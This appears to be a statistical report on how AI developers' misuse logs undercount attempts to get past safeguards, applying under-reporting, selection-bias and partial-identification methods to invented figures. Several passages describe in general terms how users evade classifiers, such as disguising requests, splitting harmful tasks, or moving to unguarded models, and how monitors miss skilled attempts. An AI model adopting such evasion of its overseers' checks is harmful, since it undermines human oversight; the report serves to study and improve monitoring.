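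Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, including those about biology and those that look like distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic says the aim is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge makes it more expensive to try hundreds of variations, but the company doesn't say how many attempts this prevents.

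Users who continue after a block usually have to change their request. Bricken and colleagues explain that sending the same request again leads to the same block because the refused text is still in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises people to edit the message and retry. This helps a nurse whose question sounded alarming, but a malicious user can also edit a message to hide its purpose. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. People can also divide harmful work into requests that each look harmless. In both cases, users still make the attempts, so *a* stays the same while *c* falls.

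Retries can also make the logs overstate misuse. Suppose 100 people would each have made one request without a filter. With the filter, all 100 are blocked the first time, 60 give up, and the other 40 each send four more versions. The logs contain 260 requests instead of 100. If 10 people eventually succeed, the success rate is about 4% per request but 10% per person. To keep *a* and *c* meaningful, the developer has to group each person's versions into one attempt.

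A developer can track some displacement within its own products. A Fable 5 user who has turned automatic switching off can manually resend a blocked message to a less capable Claude model, and Anthropic may be able to link the two requests through the account. It can't link them if the user goes to another company or runs a model on a private computer. In the invented case, users gave up on 90 attempts. If they took 30 of these to a model without safeguards and four in five succeeded, they would have 24 successes elsewhere, more than the 16 on the developer's own model. The residual misuse rate would correctly exclude those 24, but the safeguard would have prevented less harm than it seemed to.

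### Sessions that the developer does not keep

The 30-day rule for Fable 5 took effect on 9 June 2026. It affected organisations that had previously arranged for nothing to be stored, but made no difference to consumer plans, where Anthropic already kept prompts and outputs. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

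This limits what a developer can learn later. Suppose 100 sessions in one month use a new trick to get past the filters, and the safety systems flag 20 of them. An investigator who learns of the trick within the 30 days can search for all 100. Two months later, only the 20 flagged sessions are left. The 80 deleted sessions are also more likely to have succeeded than the flagged ones, since a trick that gets past one automated check may well get past another.

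Deleting sessions can also inflate the measured misuse rate by shrinking its denominator. If the developer keeps 50,000 flagged sessions out of a million and 80 of them contain misuse, the rate among the stored sessions is 1,600 per million. The correct rate of recognised misuse is 80 per million, but the developer can calculate it only if it has saved the total number of sessions separately.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged chats and sessions for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. For these customers, *c* depends almost entirely on what the automated systems detect at the time, because nobody can review a missed attempt afterwards.

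Under newer arrangements such as Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage while automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse. Keeping the logs lets these systems find patterns across sessions that they would miss if they discarded each session immediately. Anthropic sends the flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide which are correct. Unless customers report back, Anthropic may not learn how many of the flags were correct.

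The monitoring system that OpenAI previewed would also assess related interactions together, whereas OpenAI's existing safeguards for zero-retention customers assess each one separately. This could help OpenAI detect more attempts, but it could check the labels itself only if a customer chose to share the content, for example to appeal a decision.

The table shows how figures taken from the logs are likely to differ from the number of would-be attempts, the share of those attempts that would succeed with the safeguards working, and the amount of successful misuse that takes place on the service.

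| Route | Fraction that falls | Attempt count | Measured success per attempt | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | *a*; also *c* if a new account hides the user's history | Too low | Too high if the users who return are more skilled | Right if banned users stay away; too low if they return unrecognised |
| Blocking and fallback | *a* for later requests; *c* changes little if the developer keeps the prompts | About right for first requests; too low for later ones | Too low or too high, depending on which model's answers count | Too low if the count omits the fallback model's answers |
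| Early stopping | *c* | Too low | Too high | About right, unless partial answers helped |
| Changed behaviour | *a*, *c* or both | Too low if users leave or disguise requests; too high if every retry counts | Too low if every retry counts; too high if only skilled users persist | Too low if disguised successes go unrecognised; harm through other companies' models is left out |
| Retention limits | *c* | Too low | Too low if mainly failed attempts are flagged and kept | Too low |

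## Why the same logs fit very different amounts of misuse

Each of these routes lowers *a*, *c* or both, but the number of logged attempts depends only on their product, the visible fraction *v*:

expected logged attempts = would-be attempts × *v*

Suppose a developer logs 240 attempts per million sessions, after removing false alarms and grouping retries. That count could come from 250 would-be attempts if 96% reached the logs, or from 2,400 if only 10% did.

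Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases that clinics under-report. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, applied it to tuberculosis in Brazil. The expected number of recorded cases is the true rate times the chance that a clinic reports a case, so any two combinations with the same product fit the data equally well. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that full reporting is always one of the solutions. A developer that treats its logs as complete is assuming this solution, with *v* equal to 1.

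Variation between months doesn't show how many would-be attempts there were either. If would-be attempts occur independently at a steady rate, their monthly number follows a Poisson distribution, and Stoner and colleagues note that the number recorded then does too. With a million sessions a month, the number recorded would average 240, with a standard deviation of about 15, whether there were 250 would-be attempts or 2,400.

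### More records of the same kind

Economists distinguish statistical error, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with infinitely many observations. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can reduce an identification problem.

One month with 240 logged attempts gives a 95% interval of about 210 to 270 for the expected monthly number. A hundred such months narrow it to 237 to 243. The monthly number of would-be attempts is then between 247 and 253 if *v* is 0.96, and between 2,370 and 2,430 if *v* is 0.10. The extra months make both estimates more precise but don't help the developer tell which value of *v* is right.

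Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found a real case of this. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on Covid-19 vaccination. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points above the official figure, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4. At one point the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people would have been. Bradley and colleagues break the error down as follows:

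error = correlation × √((*N* − *n*) ÷ *n*) × σ

*N* is the size of the population, *n* the number of responses, and σ the standard deviation of the answers. The correlation is between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With 250,000 responses from a population of 250 million adults, the square root is about 32. When half the population is vaccinated, σ is 0.5, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of about 16 percentage points.

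The survey's error could be measured only because health authorities had counted the vaccinations separately. The error had grown from a few points in January, so the survey's trend was wrong as well as its level.

### When trends can be trusted

A trend in the logs is reliable if *v* stays the same. If *v* is 0.5 in two different months, a 20% rise in logged attempts between them means that would-be attempts also rose 20%, whatever the true numbers are.

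Hospitals face a similar question when they use an algorithm to predict complications. Clinicians treat the patients it flags, which can prevent the complications that would have confirmed its predictions. Untreated patients have unaltered outcomes, but they are mostly low-risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that a hospital can still use untreated patients to detect a change in the algorithm's accuracy, as long as the bias from leaving out treated patients is constant over time. The bias then cancels when the hospital compares two periods.

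This condition is hard to meet with misuse logs. A new filter changes *v* just when the developer wants to compare misuse before and after its introduction. Even without a new filter, *v* can drift as users gain experience. If *v* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while logged attempts stay at 240, would-be attempts have doubled from 480 to 960. Feng and colleagues discuss a similar drift in hospitals, where clinicians' trust in an algorithm changes as they gain experience with it.

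Knowing a constant *v* would let us recover the level of misuse, but not how strongly attempts in one month lead to more in the next, as can happen when someone shares a trick that worked. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) describes an epidemic simulation in which 40% of cases were reported. Dividing the counts by 0.4 did not recover how strongly one period's cases drove the next. Random losses add noise to each month's count, which weakens the apparent link between months. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) notes that, in one common model of counts over time, constant under-reporting cannot be distinguished from complete reporting of events whose influence fades gradually over several periods.

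### Two worlds with the same records

A developer usually wants an estimate to make a decision. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) works out what happens to decisions when the same records fit opposite answers. It considers a developer deciding whether to deploy an update to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The developer should deploy the update in a safe world and hold it back in a harmful one, but both worlds produce the same records beforehand.

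Any rule for deciding must work from those records, perhaps with the help of a coin toss. It therefore deploys with the same probability *p* in both worlds, holds with the same probability *q*, and abstains with the same probability *r*. Deploying is a mistake in the harmful world and holding is a mistake in the safe one. Since *p* and *q* add up to 1 − *r*, the larger of them must be at least half of that:

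probability of a mistake in at least one of the worlds ≥ (1 − *r*) ÷ 2

A rule that abstains 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds.

Suppose a developer would tighten its safeguards if it knew there were more than 1,000 would-be attempts per million sessions. Its logs contain 240 per million. If it always tightens them when it sees this count, it will be right when the true number is 2,400 and wrong when it is 250. Tossing a coin makes it wrong half the time in either case. It can still choose a policy based on which mistake would be worse, or wait for other evidence, but no analysis of the same logs can lower both error rates at once.

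Behera and Payal say the theorem applies standard arguments. They also built 272 pairs of simulated worlds with matching records and confirmed that nine decision rules made the same choices in both worlds of every pair. Because they built the pairs to match, this checks the reasoning but doesn't show how often real deployments are so ambiguous.

They then added new data on who was harmed after deployment. With 20,000 observations per world, their monitoring method classified all 272 pairs correctly. In harder tests that varied the size of the difference, the rarity of the affected group and the share of outcomes observed, it met their standard of reliability in only 4 of 18 settings. The method also requires that harmful outcomes are no more likely to be missing than harmless ones, and it cannot detect when this is false. Misuse logs are likely to fail this requirement, because most of what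 safeguards remove is misuse.

### When the loss grows with exposure

The visible fraction can also differ between users. In this invented example, accounts with more earlier blocks are more inclined to misuse the model, but less of what they would attempt reaches the logs:

| Earlier blocks | Would-be attempts per account | Visible fraction, *v* | Logged attempts per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
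| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |

The riskiest accounts look average in the logs, so a developer might conclude that earlier blocks do not predict misuse and stop giving these accounts extra attention. If the safeguard has deterred the missing attempts, an account with three earlier blocks makes only one attempt now but would make eight if the safeguard failed. If the missing attempts still happen but are not logged, the account is already making eight.

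Analysts can try to separate the true count of attempts from the chance of recording them by predicting the two from different characteristics. Stoner and colleagues warn that the data cannot show which part of the model a characteristic belongs in. Exposure to blocks belongs in both, because people who attempt more misuse are blocked more often, and the blocks then affect what they do and what the developer sees.

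Brennan and colleagues describe how badly this can go wrong in a widely used model, drawing on earlier work by Papadopoulos and Santos Silva. Write *W* for the number of would-be attempts. Then:

*W* × *v* = (*W* × *v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) × (1 − *v*)

The right-hand side is a second solution, with a different number of would-be attempts and a visible fraction of 1 − *v*. Suppose newcomers would make 300 attempts with a *v* of 0.8, and often-blocked users would make 1,200 with a *v* of 0.2. Each group then has 240 logged attempts. In the second solution, newcomers would make 1,200 attempts with a *v* of 0.2, and often-blocked users would make 300 with a *v* of 0.8. The model fits equally well either way, but the more dangerous group is often-blocked users in the first solution and newcomers in the second.

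If the developer knows that blocks lower the chance of recording, it can reject the second solution. Brennan and colleagues report that knowing the direction of one such effect is enough to identify the model. A characteristic that affects recording but not the true count would also identify it. Both methods work only if the model has the right mathematical form, and even then the estimates may be poor. In simulations with 50 data points, the true count and the chance of recording depended on different characteristics, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the characteristic that affected recording raised or lowered that chance.

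### When the safeguard stops some users more than others

Users also differ in skill. Suppose that there would be 1,000 attempts per million sessions, most of them crude, and that a safeguard prevents crude attempts far more often than skilled ones. For now, assume that users really do abandon every attempt that is missing from the logs:

| Per million sessions (invented figures) | Crude | Skilled | Total |
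|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attempts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Share prevented | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Logged attempts | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Expected successes | 0.8 | 16 | 16.8 |

The logs again contain 240 attempts. They undercount would-be attempts by 76% but give the correct rate of successful misuse, 16.8 per million sessions.

The safeguard has cut expected successes from 28 to 16.8, but success per logged attempt is 7.0%, compared with 2.8% in the original mix. Someone who looked only at this rate could conclude that the safeguard had made matters worse. The rate would also be a poor basis for a forecast. If all the deterred users came back, applying 7.0% to 1,000 attempts would give 70 successes, when the correct figure is 28.

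Now suppose that a quarter of the missing attempts in each group continued on the same model without being recorded. The logs would be unchanged, but there would be 180 more crude attempts, with 1.8 expected successes, and 10 more skilled attempts, with 1.0. The true number of successes would be 19.6, and the logs would miss 14% of them. If the unrecorded attempts succeeded twice as often as the recorded ones, perhaps because the same trick defeats both the filter and the reviewers, the true number would be 22.4 and the same logs would miss 25%.

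These errors are fairly small because most of the missing attempts are crude. They would be much larger if skilled users were better at avoiding detection. Suppose everyone continues, but 20% of crude attempts and 90% of skilled ones go unrecorded. The logs would then contain 660 of the 1,000 attempts but only 8.4 of the 28 successes, missing 70% of the harm. Without outside data, a developer can bound the possible error only by making assumptions about the unrecorded attempts.

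### Selection bias, missing data and selective labels

Selection bias, a related problem in statistics, arises when the people or events in a sample differ systematically from those outside it, as in the Facebook vaccine survey. Weighting can correct this bias if researchers know how the sample differs from the population, for example in education level.

Statisticians usually sort missing data into three categories, according to why a value is absent (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008, *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*). A value is missing completely at random if its absence has nothing to do with the data, as when a disk fails. It is missing at random if its absence depends only on things the researcher has observed. For example, a developer might lose more sessions from business customers but know which customers they were. A value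 is missing not at random if its absence depends on the missing value itself, as when a session disappears because it contained misuse.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 suspicious sessions but has lost the content of 100. Reviewers find misuse in 90 of the other 900. If the lost sessions are missing at random, about 10 of them contained misuse, for a total of about 100. If sessions with misuse were more likely to be lost, 80 of the lost sessions might have contained misuse, for a total of 170. The developer has the same data in both cases. Molenberghs and colleagues prove that for any model in which values are missing not at random, there is a model in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the missing values. The review *Missing data in ecology* explains that methods for values missing not at random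 therefore typically rely on assumptions that researchers cannot test.

Selective labels are a special case in which somebody's decision determines which outcomes become known. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a small-loan company that D'Amour advised, which was exploring whether an algorithm could improve its lending decisions. Repayment records showed who was right when the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no such records for loans that officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved.

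Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selection bias, such as reweighting, often fail in this setting even when the data include every relevant factor. For instance, if judges detain everyone of a certain type, reweighting can't help because there are no released defendants of that type to give extra weight to.

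Some conclusions require assumptions about how each person would have behaved under a different decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of monotonicity, which usually means that a decision changes everyone's behavior in the same direction, if at all. For a safeguard, this could mean that a block never leads a user to attempt more misuse. This assumption is doubtful because some people escalate after a refusal.

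Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that people react to and that determine which outcomes become visible. The paper proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the model that complete data would produce as its settings allow. This can happen even if nobody changes their behaviour. In the paper's example, every applicant has a good outcome, but the model accepts only the 10% who belong to one type. Retraining on those 10% pushes the model towards favouring that type as strongly as possible, because the training data leave out the good outcomes of the other 90%. A misuse filter retrained on its own logs could likewise get better at catching familiar attempts while learning nothing about the ones it misses.

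A developer also can't tell from misuse logs how many attempts are missing, because attempts that users never made leave no record. By contrast, a court has a file on every defendant it detains, and a lender has an application for every loan it refuses, so both know how many outcomes are missing.

### Patterns that could reveal the loss

If accounts with many earlier blocks made fewer logged attempts than newcomers, the developer would have reason to suspect a loss that grows with exposure, much as the Kilombero films raised suspicions about fever. A rise in success per logged attempt while the number of attempts fell would also be a warning, as in the example with crude and skilled users.

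Neither pattern is conclusive. If the filter is broad, many of the accounts it often blocks may belong to biologists with no harmful aims, who would make few attempts at misuse under any safeguard. Success per attempt may rise because someone has published a better jailbreak.

The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the accounts would make 1, 2, 4 and 8 attempts. If each block lowers *v* by only a fifth, *v* is 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and the logs show 1, 1.6, 2.6 and 4.1 attempts per account. Logged misuse still rises with the number of blocks, as a developer would expect from complete logs. Yet the logs are missing almost half of the would-be attempts in the riskiest group and, if the groups are equally large, 38% overall.

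Formal tests have the same limitation. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers can sometimes disprove the assumption that data are missing at random, if they define it in a testable way. They can never confirm it, because data that pass the test may still be missing for a reason the test cannot detect.

Safeguards can also make test results look reassuring. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat* (2026), a security scanner missed three expected weaknesses because a request limit ended its sessions before the weaknesses could appear. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (2026) describes a similar risk for companies that release some changes to their AI systems based on offline tests, without a live trial. Those changes may stop working as well as the tests predict, while the results from live trials of other changes look the same as before.

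## Bounds that can be drawn from incomplete logs

A developer that can't tell how much its logs have missed can still work out the lowest and highest amounts of misuse consistent with those logs. The gap between these bounds depends on what the developer assumes about the missing attempts. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a "law of decreasing credibility", by which stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but make them harder to believe. Researchers who follow this approach start with assumptions that almost anyone would accept, and add others only if they can defend them.

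Suppose a developer logs 240 misuse attempts in a million sessions, and 17 of them (7.1%) succeed. The developer believes that users made at most 960 other attempts that it did not log. All of this developer's figures, here and below, are invented.

### The worst case

The weakest approach is to assume nothing about how the missing attempts turned out. They may all have failed, or they may all have succeeded:

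lowest success share = 17 ÷ 1,200 = 1.4%

highest success share = (17 + 960) ÷ 1,200 = 81.4%

Manski gives the general formula for any outcome that is missing for some cases. Write *p* for the success share among logged attempts and *c* for the recording fraction, here 0.2. Then:

*c* × *p* ≤ true success share ≤ *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*)

The width of the range is 1 − *c*, the share of attempts that are missing. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), this is the widest range consistent with the data, because it uses no assumptions about the missing values. The residual misuse rate is between 17 and 977 successes per million sessions.

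The cap of 960 unlogged attempts has to come from evidence outside the logs. If tests with planted attempts showed that the developer records at least one attempt in five, 240 logged attempts would imply a total of at most 1,200, so at most 960 would be unlogged. A counter that keeps running when the system discards content could also help. If it showed that a filter had rejected 960 requests without saving them, the developer would know how many requests that filter had removed but would still have to allow for misuse that no filter flagged.

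Other services can suggest plausible values of *c*. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) audited the default moderation system on the social network Bluesky. In a random sample, human annotators found 4.5 times as much harmful content as the system had, so the system caught about 22% of it. This shows that a recording fraction near one-fifth is realistic, but it can't tell us any particular developer's *c*, because public posts are very different from conversations with a chatbot.

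Facts about the whole population can narrow the range further. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) does this for studies with volunteers, using information such as response rates and population averages. A developer might similarly know how many sessions it had and how they divide between countries or types of customer, even if it has lost what users typed.

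An upper bound on attempts made doesn't limit would-be attempts, because users may have given up on any number of others. To limit would-be attempts, the developer also needs a lower bound on *a*, the share of them that users still make. If *a* is at least one half, 1,200 attempts made would mean at most 2,400 would-be attempts.

Without a good cap, the worst-case bound is too wide to be of much use. Manski and Molinari (2020) faced this problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. Everyone else might or might not have had the virus, so the range for the infection rate was more than 99 percentage points wide. A developer that used its total number of sessions as a cap would have the same problem, since any of the other 999,760 sessions might contain misuse.

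### Assuming a direction

The developer can lower the upper limit by assuming that unlogged attempts succeed no more often than logged ones. The success share is then between 1.4% and 7.1%, with 17 to 85 successes per million sessions. The lower limit stays the same because the unlogged attempts may still all have failed.

Manski and Molinari made a similar assumption about Covid, that people who had not been tested were no more likely to have had the virus than people who had. This was reasonable because health services mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been close to a confirmed case. For Illinois, the assumption narrowed the range of possible infection rates to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

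A developer often has reason to expect unlogged attempts to succeed more often than logged ones, contrary to the direction assumption. Skilled users are better at getting past the filter, and the same skill can help them avoid detection afterwards. In the invented case from the start of this report, the logs held 80 of the 160 attempts but only 4 of the 16 successes, so the unlogged attempts succeeded three times as often as the logged ones. The direction assumption would put the overall success rate at no more than 5%, when it was really 10%.

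An assumption about the missing attempts is safer when the developer knows why their records are missing. Suppose that an input filter rejected 700 of the 960 missing attempts before the model could answer, and that the other 260 went unrecognized. The 700 must have failed, provided the developer counts any retry as a separate attempt. Only the outcomes of the 260 are unknown, so the share of all attempts that succeeded is between 1.4% and 23.1%. This range is wider than the one from the direction assumption, but it holds even if skilled users made all 260 attempts.

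Assumptions about labelling errors can matter just as much. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative Covid tests were wrong. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, pointed out that the upper limit then can't fall below 40%, even if every test comes back negative. Stoye assumed instead that the tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections in the people who took them. This lowered the upper limit from 51.7% to 27.9%, using the same data for Illinois and the same assumption about direction.

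The difference could be greater for misuse, which is far rarer. If a developer assumed that up to 0.1% of the sessions it labelled harmless were misuse, its upper limit could never fall below about 1,000 per million sessions. It would do better to assume a range for the share of misuse that its reviewers catch, because it can check that range on known examples of misuse.

### Limiting how selective the logs are

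A developer may be willing to say roughly how much more often its logs miss misuse than ordinary use. Suppose 2,000 of a million sessions contain misuse, and the developer logs every ordinary session but only one in ten of those with misuse. Its logs will contain 200 misuse sessions out of 998,200, or about 200 per million.

To work backwards from the logs, write *r* for the share of logged sessions that contain misuse, and λ for the rate at which the developer keeps misuse sessions divided by the rate at which it keeps ordinary ones. Then:

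true share = *r* ÷ (λ + (1 − λ) × *r*)

If the developer knows only that λ lies between *L* and *U*, the true share lies between:

*r* ÷ (*U* + (1 − *U*) × *r*) and *r* ÷ (*L* + (1 − *L*) × *r*)

*AccretionLink* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves this formula for a different problem, in which somebody chooses which of a person's public posts an observer sees. It also shows that without limits on λ, the observer can't rule out any true share between 0 and 1.

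Because misuse is rare, its true share is close to *r* divided by λ. With *r* at 240 per million and λ between *L* = 0.1 and *U* = 1, the true share is between 240 and about 2,400 per million. Missing sessions bias the result only if misuse sessions are lost at a different rate from other sessions, so a fault that deletes half of all sessions at random doesn't bias it.

The formula also applies to logs that overrepresent misuse. For example, deleting ordinary sessions sooner than flagged ones can make λ greater than 1. If λ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, the true share behind the same 240 per million could be as low as 24 per million.

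Because *λ* may depend on exposure, the developer can get a tighter upper limit by calculating one for each group of users and combining them. Suppose the logged rate is 240 per million sessions for both newcomers and users with several earlier blocks. The developer thinks *λ* is at least 0.5 for newcomers but could be as low as 0.1 for often-blocked users. The upper limits are then about 480 per million for newcomers and 2,400 for often-blocked users. If often-blocked users account for a tenth of all sessions, the combined upper limit is about 670 per million, compared with 2,400 if the developer uses the lowest *λ* for everyone.

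The weak point of this bound is *L*. If the developer keeps misuse sessions at only a fiftieth of the rate of ordinary ones, the true share is about 11,900 per million, five times the supposed upper limit, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the logs. Separately, some stored misuse may not have been recognised, so the developer needs to correct *r* for labelling errors before using the formula.

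Stoye's Covid estimates show how much an assumption of this kind can lower the upper limit. For Italy on 24 April 2020, the upper limit on the infection rate was 16.9% if infected people's odds of getting a test were at least as high as other people's. It fell to 9.4% if their odds were at least twice as high, and to 5.1% if they were at least five times as high. Stoye regarded the last assumption as restrictive. He also noted that infected people could be less likely to get tested, for example if they avoided a test because of stigma. Misuse logs often have this problem, because people who misuse a model try to avoid being logged.

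### Comparing two safeguard settings

Sometimes the developer wants to know whether one safeguard setting works better than another, but the settings affect what it records. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) presents a method for a similar problem in a study of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers randomly chose who could join, but they could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had a job.

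Suppose a developer assigns accounts at random to a standard filter or a stricter one, and observes ten million sessions under each. It logs 2,400 attempts with 240 successes under the standard filter, and 2,280 attempts with 80 successes under the stricter one. If the stricter filter only ever removes records, 120 of the 2,400 attempts are ones that it would have kept out of the logs. The developer doesn't know which 120, but it can work out the two extremes:

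1. If all 120 were successes, the other 2,280 contain 120 successes, or 5.3%.
2. If all 120 were failures, the other 2,280 contain 240 successes, or 10.5%.
3. Under the stricter filter, the success share was 80 ÷ 2,280, or 3.5%.

Among attempts that the developer would log under either setting, the stricter filter therefore lowers the success share by 1.8 to 7.0 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error.

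Random assignment makes the number of would-be attempts about the same under both settings, so the developer doesn't need to know it. The number cancels in the calculation of the share to remove, which is 120 ÷ 2,400, or 5%. In the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people in week 90, but Lee's range for the programme's effect on wages was only 4.2% to 4.3% because the programme had hardly changed how many people had jobs. By the end of the fourth year the programme had raised employment, so the range was wider. Allowing for sampling error, Lee could rule out effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%. The worst-case method gave a range from −75% to 80%.

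The method is less useful when the settings log very different numbers of attempts. If the stricter filter left only 1,800 logged attempts, the 600 to remove from the looser filter's log could include all 240 of its successes. With 80 successes still logged under the stricter filter, that filter could have lowered the success rate by as much as 8.9 percentage points or raised it by as much as 4.4.

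The method can also give a wrong answer if the stricter filter adds some records. A block might draw a reviewer's attention to misuse that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or provoke a user into trying something more obvious. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the assumption is only roughly true. The treatment had no effect, but the method's bounds on the effect were 0.02 and 1.46.

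Lee notes that researchers can't test this assumption with data on outcomes, treatment and selection alone. He describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that doesn't need the assumption, but it works only if the shares of cases recorded under the two settings add up to more than 100%. A developer that records about a third of would-be attempts under each setting couldn't use it.

Even when the assumption holds, the result doesn't cover attempts that neither setting records. A stricter filter could reduce success among recorded attempts without affecting a jailbreak that escapes the reviewers and both filters.

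### When the logs show no successes

A developer may find no successful misuse at all. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen. If there have been no complications in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from finding the highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no complications. If each operation has a risk *q*, the chance of no complications in *n* operations is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*.

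The rule assumes that the surgeon would notice every complication. If a developer records only a fraction *c* of successful attempts, the chance that a session contains a recorded success is *c* × *q*, so the limit becomes:

upper 95% limit = 3 ÷ (*c* × *n*)

With no recorded successes in a million sessions, the upper limit on the rate of successful misuse is 3 per million if the developer would have recorded every success, and 12 per million if it would have recorded only a quarter of them. In the second case, the developer would need four million sessions without a recorded success to lower the limit to 3 per million. If a method of misuse never leaves a record, the fraction of successes recorded, *c*, is zero for that method, and no number of sessions without a recorded success sets a limit on its rate.

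The value of *c* has to be the one for successes. In the earlier hypothetical example, that value is 0.25, which gives a limit of 12 per million. Using 0.5, the value for all attempts, would wrongly give 6 per million.

The rule also treats sessions as independent. If the million sessions came from 50,000 users, and each user either misuses the model repeatedly or never does, the developer has observed closer to 50,000 independent cases. With complete records, the limit would be 6 per 100,000 users.

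*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses the related question of how much our beliefs should change when testers try to make a model misbehave and fail. Suppose we want to know whether the model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. Seeing no harmful answers to 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is weak evidence for the lower rate.

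The same reasoning shows how much incomplete logs weaken a developer's evidence. Suppose the true rate of successful misuse is either 10 or 5 per million sessions, and the logs of a million sessions show none. If the logs are complete, finding none is about 150 times as likely at the lower rate. If they record only a quarter of successes, it is 3.5 times as likely, and if they record a tenth, only 1.6 times. Kaur argues that for harms below a certain rate, no test of practical size can provide good evidence of safety unless it detects them better.

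### Tipping points and sampling error

When a developer can't defend any particular limit on *c*, the recording fraction for successes, it can still report how its conclusion depends on *c*, much as Lee and Small did for malaria with β. Suppose it considers the model acceptable if there are fewer than 50 successes per million sessions, and it has recorded 17 per million. Its estimate is then 17 ÷ *c*, which reaches 50 when *c* is 0.34, the tipping point at which the conclusion reverses.

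The table also shows 95% intervals, which allow for chance variation in the number of recorded successes. One interval is for a single month of a million sessions, and the other is for ten such months with the same average.

| Share of successes recorded, *c* | Estimated successes per million | Interval from one month | Interval from ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 10–27 | 15–20 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 20–54 | 29–40 |
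| 0.34 | 50 | 29–80 | 43–58 |
| 0.25 | 68 | 40–109 | 58–79 |
| 0.1 | 170 | 99–272 | 145–198 |

To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 50, the developer needs the whole interval to be below 50. This requires *c* to be at least 0.54 with one month of data, or at least 0.40 with ten months. More data cannot lower the requirement below 0.34, because that limit comes from the missing records.

In Stoye's Covid data, the sampling errors were at least a hundred times smaller than the estimates, while the bounds were often tens of percentage points apart.

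If the decision depends on the number of would-be attempts, the developer can find a tipping point for *v*, the visible fraction, in the same way. With 240 logged attempts and a threshold of 1,000 would-be attempts, the tipping point is 0.24.

A tipping point can also be stated as how much the missing attempts would have to differ from the logged ones to change a conclusion. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) assumes that the average of the unobserved values is within some distance *K* of the observed average. Suppose the developer wants the overall success share to be below 10%, and 960 attempts are missing. The share reaches 10% if 10.7% of the missing attempts succeed, compared with 7.1% of the logged ones, so the tipping point is a *K* of 3.6 percentage points. The difference was 10 points in the earlier invented case, which suggests that a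 conclusion with this tipping point would be fragile.

If researchers have chosen at random which values to observe, they can calculate how likely a difference larger than *K* is. Missing misuse attempts aren't chosen at random, so the developer has to judge *K* from other evidence. It can at least use a tipping point to decide what to look for. In the example with 50 successes per million, it only needs to find out whether *c* is comfortably above 0.34, not measure it precisely.

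### Whether wide bounds are useful

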